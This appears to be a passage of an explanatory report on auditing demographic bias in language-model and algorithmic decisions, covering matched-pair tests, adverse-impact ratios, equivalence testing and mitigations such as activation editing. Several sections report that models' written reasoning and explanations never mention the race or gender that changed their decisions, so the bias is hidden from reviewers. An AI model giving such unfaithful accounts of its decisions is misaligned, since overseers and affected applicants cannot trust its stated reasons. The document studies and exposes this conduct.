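Pairs with the same result for both versions don't affect the gap between the two rates, because they add equally to both. Opposite effects cancel. If 14 pairs out of 400 favour A and 14 favour B, the gap is zero, although the decision differed in 28 pairs. An auditor should therefore also report the flip rate, (n_A + n_B) / n. Some language models give different answers to the same prompt, so the auditor also needs to run the same version twice and measure how often the decision changes without a swap.

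A matched-pair test measures the influence of the cue, which may differ from the influence of the attribute. Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that their results don't represent the average Black applicant, who may not have a distinctive name. A name might also suggest social class. They checked this by comparing each name's callback rate with the education of mothers who gave their babies that name, and found little relationship.

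The measured effect also depends on the design of the test. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports that the choice of audit instrument can affect measurements of language models' decisions about as much as demographic bias does, and bias can be absent until a hiring prompt is made realistic. Results for one model may also not hold for the next. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) describes an audit of 14 language models, each tested on 24,024 paired job postings, in which the direction of the racial gap reversed between generations of models. Models that favoured Black-coded names did so by 0.4 to 3.0 points.

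### Comparing outcomes across groups

An outcome comparison needs no invented cases. It needs the model's decisions about real people and a record of each person's group. Let s_A be the share of Group A that the model selects and s_B the share of Group B, where A is the group with the higher rate. The usual measures are

difference in rates = s_A − s_B

ratio of rates = s_B / s_A.

The four-fifths rule, which is the 80% rule behind Feldman and colleagues' proxy test, flags a ratio below 0.8. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, apply a fuller version, which also requires the difference to be too large to put down to chance. They calculate

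z = (s_B − s_A) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)],

where n_A and n_B are now the numbers of applicants in each group and p is the selection rate for both groups together. A value of z at least 1.96 away from zero counts as statistically significant. If an employer selects 20 of 40 applicants from Group A and 14 of 40 from Group B, the ratio is 0.70 but z is only about −1.4, so the rule finds no adverse impact. With 400 applicants in each group and the same rates, z is about −4.3 and the rule does find it.

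The difference and the ratio can rank two systems in opposite orders. In the résumé experiment, the difference was 3.2 points and the ratio was 0.67, well below four-fifths. Across all the decisions that Bommasani and colleagues studied, hiring software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The difference there is larger, at 5.8 points, but the ratio is closer to equal, at 0.90. The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts successes or failures. Employers in the résumé experiment did not contact 90.35% of the white applicants and 93.55% of the Black applicants, and the ratio of those rates is 0.97. Readers of an audit need the rates themselves to judge either summary.

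The legal standing of the four-fifths rule is changing. In June 2026 the US Justice Department concluded that the guidelines containing the rule are unlawful, and OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has removed references to them from its hiring regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines. These moves don't change Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. According to the National Law Review, the law still covers practices with a disparate impact, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it.

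### Why the two measurements can disagree

In the earlier lending example, the model scored applicants by district once the group column was removed. A matched-pair test that swaps only the group label shows no influence, because the model never receives the label. But if the lender approves people at the rates the model gives, the outcome gap is still 10.8 points.

An auditor using matched pairs can detect a model's reliance on a proxy only by swapping the proxy itself. Moving an otherwise identical applicant from the north of the city to the south lowers the chance of approval by 18 points. This method works for proxies the auditor has thought of, but a model may use hundreds of weak ones.

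The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose the developer restores the group label and adds 10.8 points to every Group B applicant's chance of approval. The outcome gap disappears, but in a matched-pair test, changing the label now changes the chance of approval by 10.8 points. This is an improvement for someone who wants equal approval rates but a new problem for someone who wants the label to make no difference.

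Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, found an outcome gap of this kind in 20,000 anonymized loan applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. None of the models received the sensitive attributes. A simple model, a form of logistic regression, still had a ratio of 0.67 for a group marginalized by ethnicity and socioeconomic position. Even among people who merited approval, that group's approval rate was 16.5 points lower, a gap called the equal-opportunity difference. A neural network predicted defaults better, with an AUROC of 0.792 against 0.734, but its ratio was worse, at 0.58. More capable models can extract more from the remaining data, possibly including more about the deleted attribute.

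### What a passing ratio leaves in place

Alcarva also tested several mitigations. Reweighing, which gives some examples more weight so that group and outcome are no longer associated in the training data, raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUROC by 1.1 points. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a model against a second model built to detect the group, reached a ratio of 0.84 with an AUROC of 0.765. Both ratios pass the four-fifths threshold, with little loss of accuracy.

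Raising the ratio from 0.67 to 0.85 reduces the gap between the groups but doesn't remove it. If a lender approves 60% of the favoured group, its approval rate for the other group rises from about 40% to 51%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to nine. At a ratio of exactly 0.80, the gap would be 12 points and the lender would still pass. The 0.80 threshold is a convention for deciding which gaps deserve investigation, and nothing in the data or the model makes it the point at which an attribute stops mattering.

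The lending example shows that a model can pass while still relying on a proxy for the group. The lender's past decisions had a ratio of 0.57 (40% against 70%). Deleting the group column raised the ratio to 0.82 (49.6% against 60.4%), so the model passes, although a proxy causes all of the remaining gap.

A ratio from a small sample is also uncertain. If a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 51 of 100 from the other, the ratio is 0.85, but the data are compatible with true ratios from about 0.66 to 1.09. With 10,000 applicants in each group, the range narrows to about 0.83 to 0.87, so the lender can be confident that the ratio is above 0.8.

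### "No significant difference" and "no difference"

A developer runs 400 matched pairs through a hiring model. In 18 pairs the model accepts only the version with a man's name, in 10 it accepts only the version with a woman's name, and in the other 372 it makes the same decision for both. The gap in acceptance rates is (18 − 10)/400, or 2 percentage points in favour of men.

A split of 18 to 10 could easily arise by chance. If the name made no difference, each of the 28 split pairs would be like a coin toss, and 28 tosses come out at least this uneven about 18% of the time. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the gap is not statistically significant. Many developers would report finding no significant gender difference, and many readers would take this to mean that there was no difference.

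A confidence interval gives a better account of what the test found. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from one sample to another, is

SE = (1/n) √[n_A + n_B − (n_A − n_B)²/n].

The standard error here is √(28 − 0.16)/400, or 1.32 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap, so it runs from −0.6 to 4.6 points. That range includes both zero and a gap of 4 points, which would matter a great deal to applicants, and the test was too small to distinguish between them.

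If the developer runs 4,000 pairs and finds the same proportions, with 180 favouring men and 100 favouring women, the standard error falls to 0.42 points and the interval runs from 1.2 to 2.8. The model and the 2-point gap are unchanged, but the gap is now clearly significant. A developer who wants to report "no significant difference" can therefore do so by testing fewer cases.

In Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, the callback gap between white-sounding and Black-sounding names was 3.26 percentage points among women, which was highly significant. The gap among men was almost the same, at 3.04 points, but it narrowly missed significance because the researchers had sent less than a third as many résumés with men's names. Among women applying for sales jobs, the gap was 1.54 points and far from significant. That group had only about 1,000 résumés, so the 95% interval runs from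 roughly −1.7 to 4.8 points, and the true gap could be zero or larger than the average for the whole experiment.

These formulas assume that the pairs are independent. A developer who makes 4,000 pairs by putting 100 pairs of names on each of 40 résumés gets much less information than 4,000 independent pairs would give, because an oddity in one résumé affects 100 results. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked that their overall result stayed significant when they allowed for similarities among responses from the same employer or to the same first name.

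### Deciding beforehand how large a gap is tolerable

A developer who wants to show that a gap is small needs an equivalence test rather than an ordinary significance test. A significance test starts by assuming there is no difference, and a small or noisy sample may not provide enough evidence to reject that assumption. An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the developer. Before collecting any results, the developer sets the largest tolerable gap, called the margin, and can claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero.

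The table applies this to the two tests above.

| Test | Measured gap | 95% interval | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 pairs | 2 points | −0.6 to 4.6 | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| 4,000 pairs | 2 points | 1.2 to 2.8 | Gap exceeds the margin | Gap is within the margin |

The larger test shows that a gap can be significantly different from zero and still pass. With a margin of 3 points, the developer may say that the name changes acceptance rates by less than 3 points, but not that it has no effect. (Statisticians often use a 90% interval for equivalence tests, which limits the risk of wrongly passing a model to 5%. The conclusions in the table would be the same.)

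It matters that the developer chooses the margin before measuring the gap, because one who has already seen an interval of 1.2 to 2.8 points can choose a margin of 3 and pass. The developer also needs to justify the size of the margin, taking into account the share of applicants the model accepts. If a model accepts half of all applicants, a 2-point gap might mean 50% against 48%, a ratio of 0.96. If it accepts one in ten, the same gap might mean 10% against 8%, a ratio of 0.80.

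A smaller margin requires more pairs. If 7% of pairs split, as in this example, and the splits favor each side equally, a developer needs about 2,700 pairs to get an interval that extends 1 percentage point on each side of zero. Halving the margin requires four times as many, about 10,800. In practice the splits will rarely be exactly even, so a developer should plan for more. Because every interval has some width, a matched-pair test can put an upper limit on a cue's influence in the cases tested, but it can't prove that the influence is absent, however many pairs it uses.

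### Gaps that an average hides

A large, precise audit can still miss a gap if it combines cases that should be analyzed separately. Bommasani and colleagues found this in data from pymetrics, a company whose software screened applicants for 156 employers. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database, then used it to decide which applicants to recommend. The data cover about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022.

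The classifiers scored how people played, without using their names or race, so swapping a name would not have changed the scores. Across all the jobs combined, every racial group's selection rate was more than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, consistent with an earlier analysis by pymetrics' own researchers. But the US guidelines apply to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race, 10.62% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants. Those positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black candidates. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.32% of positions and 14.74% of applications.

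These figures already allow for some positions failing by chance when researchers test hundreds of them. Without that correction, 17.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions at the same rate as the most successful group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, explains how this can happen with an imaginary tool. The tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, so the two patterns cancel out. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Dunham that this is "roughly the pattern we found" (*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, 2026). The published counts suggest that cancelling is only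 part of the explanation, because after the correction 82 positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants and only four had one on white applicants. Jobs without gaps may also have diluted the gaps in other jobs.

An average can also mislead when groups apply for different jobs, because one group can seem to do better even if no job favours it. In this invented example, 1,000 people from each group apply to the same employer.

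| Job | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 160 of 200 (80%) | 600 of 800 (75%) | 0.94 |
| Finance | 400 of 800 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs together | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 660 of 1,000 (66%) | 1.18 |

Group B has a lower selection rate for both jobs and falls far short of the four-fifths rule in finance, but it has the higher rate overall because most of its members applied for the job that is easier to get. Bommasani and colleagues criticize New York City's guidance on auditing hiring software because its worked example appears to merge data from different positions and employers, which can hide this kind of disparity.

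Combining groups of people can hide just as much. Women as a whole faced adverse impact in 1.75% of positions, which received 0.56% of women's applications. Black women faced it in 8.48% of positions, which received 43.84% of their applications. Black men faced it in a similar share of positions, so the cause appears to be mainly race. An audit that compared only women with men would have found almost nothing wrong.

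The study is limited as an account of discrimination because about 60% of applicants did not report their race and the researchers had no independent measure of who would have done the jobs well. They also could not tell whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well, which matters in US law. pymetrics had tried to prevent these gaps. In an earlier study funded by the company, researchers inspected seven of its models and found that each had been trained under a constraint against adverse impact. A model can satisfy such a constraint on its training data and still produce a gap among the people who apply.

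Matched-pair tests have the same weakness if the cases come from too few settings. Bertrand and Mullainathan found no statistically detectable difference in the racial gap from one occupation to another, but their experiment covered only sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs, and some of the groups were small. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues ran a much larger résumé experiment with human employers, sending 36,880 applications to 9,220 advertisements for graduate jobs (*Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, 2026). In management occupations, callbacks for Black men, Black women, white women and Hispanic men were 18% to 28% lower than for otherwise identical white men. The gaps were smaller in jobs where employers could rely on verifiable criteria such as tests and certificates. If a model has learned from decisions like these, an auditor who tests it only on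 routine jobs may see only the smallest gaps in its decisions.

### Teams of models

Some developers now have several copies of a language model discuss a case before giving a joint answer, hoping the group will correct individual mistakes. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether discussion also corrects racial bias. They took 120 real emergency-department cases and wrote versions of each that differed only in the patient's race. Five copies of a model each assigned the patient an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, discussed the case for two rounds, and passed their answers to a final step that made the decision. They repeated the test with five different models and four patterns of communication: every copy reads every other copy, a ring, a chain, and a hub that relays messages.

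In all 20 combinations, the team gave the Black version of the patient more urgent care on average than the white version, by 0.019 to 0.069 of a level. A gap of 0.05 equals moving one patient in 20 up by one level, which is small for any single patient but could affect who waits in a crowded department. The 20 results all come from the same 120 cases, so they are not independent, but the gap did not favour the white version in any of the 60 separate runs.

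The individual models already had this bias. Before any discussion, swapping the patient's race changed the urgency level in 6.2% to 10.6% of readings. The models' answers varied from run to run, so some of these changes were random, but random changes should go equally in both directions. With Llama, 99 favoured the Black version and 11 the white one. A matched-pair test on a single model would therefore have revealed the direction of the team's bias, though not its size. The gap grew during discussion in 12 of the 20 combinations and shrank in seven. In one team it rose from 0.033 to 0.064, and in another it fell from 0.056 to 0.025. No communication pattern was consistently better.

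Checking one version of a patient at a time would have missed the bias. The models' urgency levels were about equally accurate for Black and white versions. When the researchers had two of the models explain their answers, the team's decision differed between versions in 62 of 720 paired runs, and none of the 1,983 explanations from those runs mentioned race. Wang and colleagues call this "disparity laundering", meaning that each record looks reasonable and the inequality appears only when two records are compared.

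They also report one case in which a gap appeared only when models worked together. Single models showed no sex bias on a matched-pair test, but in teams with a hub, the first round of discussion shifted orders for medical imaging towards male patients in all ten cases where the gap changed. The shift had disappeared by the final decision. Ten cases are few, and the researchers examined six kinds of decision and four patterns of communication, so such a run could have appeared somewhere by chance. The result is better treated as a reason to test whole teams than as an established effect.

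Instructing the final step to be fair or deleting every mention of race from its input changed the gap by no more than about 0.02 of a level in any combination, because the earlier urgency scores already reflected the patient's race. Asking every copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20. Deleting race before any copy received the case barely changed accuracy. It necessarily brought the matched-pair gap to zero, because the two versions were then identical. The test can't show whether a gap would remain between real Black and white patients, whose records differ in more than one word.

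## Lowering the attribute's influence in a language model

Developers can't always delete an attribute from a language model's input, because a résumé without a name may still reveal it. They can instead try to stop the model from responding to it. They can instruct the model not to discriminate, edit its representation while it runs, or train it further after pre-training, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. All three methods can narrow a measured gap between groups, but a narrower gap doesn't show that the information is gone.

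### Instructions not to discriminate

Instructions are the easiest way to lower an attribute's influence, and they seem to work in simple tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025) confirmed this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, but also showed that the effect disappears easily. They took up to 120 real résumés of IT workers, gave each names and pronouns suggesting a Black or white man or woman, and asked language models whether to interview the candidate. They tested versions of three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open ones (Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B, Gemma-3 27B and Mistral Small 24B).

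Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions:

1. A short reminder that discrimination by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal.
2. A stronger warning that demographic characteristics must not affect the decision in either direction, because of the legal consequences for the company.
3. An instruction to check for hidden assumptions and for requirements that the job doesn't really need.
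4. A long statement on fair hiring, which warned that a language model might favour one group even with good intentions.

With a bare prompt, the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates, averaged over the four instructions, was no more than 2 percentage points in any model. The researchers then added details a real employer might include: the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The average gap rose to 11.6 points in Mistral Small and to between 6 and 9 points in the commercial models. The wording of the instruction also affected the gap, in ways that were hard to predict. Mistral's gap was 4.1 points with the strong legal warning and 14.9 points with the instruction to check for hidden assumptions.

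The average gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused them, but after they deleted it, gaps of similar size remained in the commercial models. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction.

Asking the models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer helped in some cases. It cut Gemini's race gap almost to zero, but GPT-4o still had a gap of 3.8 points. When the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, Gemini's race gap rose to 7.2 points and GPT-4o's gender gap rose from 3.8 to 7.8.

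The written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any explanation that mentioned race or gender. The researchers also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length, changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either. In one example, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" on the same résumé. It listed a government and military background as a possible drawback for both, but judged Williams's skills transferable and counted Baker's lack of experience at modern technology companies against him.

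Removing names did not eliminate the bias either. The researchers added membership of a college alumni network to anonymous résumés. Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, suggested a Black candidate, and Georgetown and Emory suggested a white one. Because a college can also suggest prestige or a region, the researchers matched the colleges by city and chose ones of broadly similar academic standing. When the prompt included Meta's details, Gemma-3 12B and Mistral Small favoured the candidates from historically Black colleges by an average of 7.6 points.

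Telling a smaller model not to discriminate can increase its bias. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) asked Gemma 2B to accept or reject invented university and job applicants whose names suggested that they were Asian, Black, Latino or white. They scored its bias from 0, when all four groups always got the same decision, to 50, when the model always accepted two groups and rejected the other two. Telling the model not to discriminate raised the score from 13.5 to 19.6 for university admissions and from 8.6 to 20.3 for hiring. An instruction that disclaimed affirmative action brought both scores to zero, but only because the model then rejected everyone, so a developer who reported only the score could present this as a complete success.

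### Training after pre-training

After pre-training, companies train most language models further to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. This stage is called post-training or alignment. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested how this stage changes which job candidates models choose. They created résumés for 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment, and asked each of 29 models to choose between two candidates 70,800 times. Every résumé stated the candidate's gender and race, and whether they had a disability.

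Twenty of the models had undergone post-training and nine had not. The researchers formed ten matched pairs, each with one model from before post-training and one from after. The table shows their estimates for these pairs, converted into the change in a candidate's odds of selection when qualifications are equal.

| Candidate | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Woman rather than man | 2.6% higher | 13.5% higher |
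| Black rather than white | 1.9% higher | 10.1% higher |
| Disabled rather than not disabled | 3.4% lower | 8.3% lower |

With 13.5% higher odds, a woman would be chosen over an equally qualified man about 53% of the time. On the researchers' scale, the logarithm of the odds, post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%.

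These percentages need careful interpretation because the models barely responded to qualifications before post-training either. A model that chooses almost at random will show little bias of any kind. Post-training increased the weight on each qualification by 235% to 352%, so the effects of gender and race grew somewhat faster than those of qualifications, while the disability penalty grew more slowly. Measured against the value the models placed on education, the disability penalty shrank from roughly 1.6 years of schooling to 0.9. But post-training increased the penalty when measured by the chance of getting the job, which is what a disabled applicant cares about.

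One possible cause is the training data. Wang, Shen and Thaler examined the safety-related part of the post-training data for Olmo-3, the only model family in the study whose training data is fully open. Conversations advocating equal standing for disabled people were 34% less common than similar conversations about gender and 40% less common than those about race. This fits the pattern in the results, but proving the connection would require retraining the model on more balanced data.

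Other studies have found that post-trained models treat groups almost equally. Karvonen and Marks found this with their bare prompts. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports minimal differences in GPT-4's answers to 70 yes-or-no decision questions. These results are compatible with those of Wang, Shen and Thaler, because the tasks and cues differ.

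When a model judges candidates one at a time, a small preference changes the outcome only for those near the borderline. The four open models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates under the bare prompts, so few were near it. With Meta's details added, acceptance fell to 54% in Gemma-3 12B and 40% in Mistral Small, the two open models with the largest race gaps. The lower acceptance rate can't explain the whole change in the gaps. A fixed preference would have roughly doubled Mistral's gap as acceptance fell from 87% to 40%, but the gap grew almost sixfold. In a forced choice between two candidates, one must lose, so a slight preference can decide any close contest.

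Labels are also stronger cues than names because they state a person's race rather than suggest it. They also let researchers study disability, which names don't reveal. The bare prompts that produced near-equal treatment all contained an anti-bias instruction. The forced-choice prompt had no such instruction, only the job requirements, two résumés and a request to pick one.

### Bias that remains when nobody names the group

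Post-training can reduce bias in a model's answers about a named group but leave bias triggered by subtler cues. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues compared these two kinds of bias in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). They measured overt stereotypes by asking models directly about African Americans. For covert stereotypes, they used 2,019 tweets in African American English and translations into standard American English, so that "they be feelin too real" became "they feel too real". They measured which adjectives each model was likely to use to describe the writer of each text.

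GPT-4's top adjectives included "intelligent" and "ambitious" when the prompt named African Americans, but "aggressive" and "ignorant" when it only quoted African American English. In imaginary trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the conviction rate across the models tested was 68.7% for speakers of African American English and 62.1% for speakers of standard English.

The researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, a successor trained on human feedback (people's judgements of its answers), to see what training had changed. They rated how favourable each model's top adjectives were on a scale from −2 to 2.

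| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Prompt only quotes the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The improvement in the first row was highly significant, but the small change in the second could easily be due to chance. The comparison covers only two models, which may differ in more than human feedback. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers screen out open racism because people readily recognize it, while far fewer know to look for prejudice against a dialect.

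The 12 models in that study, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers have repeated the test on newer ones. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. All 19 labelled people with Black names hireable more often than people with white names, by an average of 3.1 points. When he instead rewrote short self-introductions in African American English, all 19 labelled the writer hireable less often, by an average of 30.5 points. An employer who tested only names would conclude that the models slightly favour Black applicants.

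Some of the 30-point penalty may be due to the use of informal English in a professional setting rather than to race. Törnberg compared only two varieties of English, so his test can't separate the two effects. Hofmann and colleagues tested older models and found that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against non-standard English adequately explained the stereotypes.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) describes another retest, on Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. The models rated paired tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. They rated the African American English versions less favourably, and the difference grew when they saw both versions together, as they might when ranking applicants. It grew further when the prompt named the dialect. This last increase casts some doubt on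 the idea that training has dealt with overt bias, though naming a dialect beside an example of it is different from asking about African Americans as a group.

The same team also tried to remove the bias by fine-tuning models to give each tweet in African American English the score that its standard English version had received. This narrowed the difference on some traits when the models rated tweets separately, but the improvement was less consistent when they compared tweets side by side.

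Researchers have found a similar split between overt and covert bias using word associations. GPT-4 did well on standard tests of bias. On one set of questions that lacked the information needed for an answer, it correctly said so 98% of the time instead of relying on a stereotype. Bai and colleagues then gave GPT-4 and seven other models an indirect test, based on a psychological test of people's automatic associations. The model receives a shuffled list of words and writes one of two group labels beside each. The score is

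share of the first set of words given the stereotypical label + share of the second set given the stereotypical label − 1.

A score of 0 means the response shows no overall stereotype, and 1 means it follows the stereotype completely. In one typical response, GPT-4 assigned five of seven science subjects to "boy" and five of seven humanities subjects to "girl", for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black", for a score of 1. Across the eight models, the researchers found stereotypical associations for 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tested.

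"Black" and "white" are also colours with their own associations, so a high score may partly reflect the words. Replacing the labels with African names lowered the scores, though some bias remained. Bai and colleagues also had GPT-4 recommend one of two candidates for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job, and it tended to recommend the white candidate as the executive. Newer models often favour Black candidates when deciding whom to interview or hire, but those tasks don't involve choosing which of two people suits the higher-status job, so they don't show that this bias has disappeared.

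Results from newer models are mixed. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports little overt stereotyping but marked covert stereotyping in models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on 15 of the stereotypes for which the original study had found consistent bias, comparing answers with and without a reasoning stage.

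| Model family | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning greatly reduced the scores of the GPT and Claude models and had little or no effect on the other two. The GPT figures come from two different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole drop. Apsel and Jones found no similar reduction for associations unrelated to social groups. Reasoning may therefore lead some models to filter out stereotyped answers while the underlying associations remain.

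### Editing the representation while the model runs

A developer with access to a model's internal numbers can change them directly, rather than relying on instructions or training, which don't specify how the model should ignore the attribute. Nguyen and Tan did this with Gemma 2B, whose representation at each layer contains 2,048 numbers. They searched for a set of directions in that representation along which swapping two applicants' values would produce the same decision as swapping their names. A set of 500 directions matched the effect of a name swap about 85% of the time. They then replaced every applicant's values along those directions with the average across applicants. This lowered the bias score by 57% for admissions (from 13.5 to 5.8) and by 38% for hiring (from 8.6 to 5.3).

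The edit did not transfer reliably to new prompts. One set of directions learned from admissions also worked for hiring, where it cut the score from 7.3 to 2.7. But when the researchers presented university applicants as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the edit reduced the overall acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, the edit cut the score from 22.3 to 4.8, but averaging the entire layer reduced it almost as much, so the result is little evidence about the race directions specifically. The edits transferred even less well in Llama 3.2 3B.

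Karvonen and Marks took this failure into account when designing their own test. They found the directions using simple synthetic texts about decisions such as hiring and lending, then checked whether the edit worked on real résumés. Their method, affine concept editing, changes the model's activations, which are the numbers that each layer computes for each token (a word or part of a word). For race, the steps at each layer are:

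1. Average the activations for texts about each group, to get two lists of numbers, r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that numbers with a wide natural spread don't dominate. Rescale the result to length 1 to get a direction, u.
3. Measure where each group's average lies along u and take the midpoint: b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
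4. Move every new activation v along u until it reaches the midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

The dot in r₊·u means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, which gives a position along the direction. Ordinary activation steering adds a chosen vector to the representation, whereas this method moves each activation by whatever amount brings it to the midpoint. The researchers edited race and gender together, at every layer and every token.

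In an invented two-dimensional example, the groups' averages are (15, 10) and (5, 5), so the difference is (10, 5). Dividing by the standard deviations, 8 and 3, gives (1.25, 1.67), and rescaling to length 1 gives u = (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 17 and 7 along u, and their midpoint is 12. The edit moves both averages to this midpoint by shifting the first back 5 units, to (12, 6), and the second forward 5 units, to (8, 9).

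The table shows the results when the prompt included Meta's details. Gaps are in percentage points, averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. A positive gap means the model favoured Black candidates. The ability scores come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

| Model | Race gap before edit | Race gap after edit | MMLU score | Candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
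| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |

Across all tests of the edit, the average gaps for race and gender were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the candidate's college was the only hint of their race, although the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction. In Gemma-3 12B, a 7.6-point gap in favour of candidates from historically Black colleges became a 2.1-point gap in favour of other candidates.

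These averages combine gaps that sometimes favour opposite groups, so they make the edit look more precise than it is. After the edit, Mistral's race gap ranged from 3.2 points in favour of white candidates to 1.8 points in favour of Black candidates, depending on the instruction. The largest gap with any single instruction was 4.5 points for race and 5.4 for gender. Each of these figures comes from about 220 pairs of decisions, and the 2.5-point limit describes the measured averages, so the true gaps could be larger.

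General ability fell by less than half a point for two models but by 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. A simpler edit, which set the position along each direction to zero, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The original edit also changed acceptance rates. Mistral's gap closed mainly because its acceptance rate for Black candidates fell from 45.5% to 32.7%, while the rate for white candidates hardly changed. Gemma-3 12B accepted more of both groups. Karvonen and Marks attribute these shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain why Gemma-3 12B accepted more Black candidates when it had already favoured them.

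Transfer was better than in the earlier study, which is encouraging, but the cause is unclear. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and edited one direction per attribute at every layer, while Nguyen and Tan edited hundreds of directions at a single layer. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

The results show a large reduction in influence, but they don't show that the edited activations carry no information about race or gender. In the two-number example, the groups' averages after the edit are (12, 6) and (8, 9). These match along u, but the first number still differs by 4, so a linear probe could still use it. The difference remains because dividing by the standard deviations makes u point in a different direction from the line between the two averages. Even linear erasure requires the averages to match in every direction, and matching them would still leave nonlinear patterns,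 as in the earlier example of two groups at opposite corners of a square.

Karvonen and Marks trained no probe on the edited activations and report no other measure of residual information. In an appendix, they describe searching the models for features related to race and gender, but they did this to predict which models would become biased, and the results were inconclusive. In their introduction, they present internal editing as a way to remove a model's ability to represent demographic attributes. In their discussion of limitations, they claim more narrowly that the edit aims to neutralize the attributes' influence on decisions without necessarily erasing the model's representations of race or gender.

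## Testing whether the attribute can still be read from inside the model

Karvonen and Marks narrowed their models' hiring gaps but did not probe the edited activations. A carefully designed probing test could have shown whether race and gender were still readable there.

### How to run the test

A sound probing test has six steps:

1. Freeze the model, so that training the probe can't alter the representation.
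2. Record the representation at the exact point that the claim concerns, such as the output of the last layer.
3. Divide people, rather than documents, into a training set and a test set. If one patient's notes appear in both, a probe can score well by recognizing the patient.
4. Train fresh probes of several kinds, including a linear one and a nonlinear one. A fresh probe is one that had no part in the mitigation.
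5. Score the probes on the test set and compare the results with the chance baseline, allowing for sampling error.
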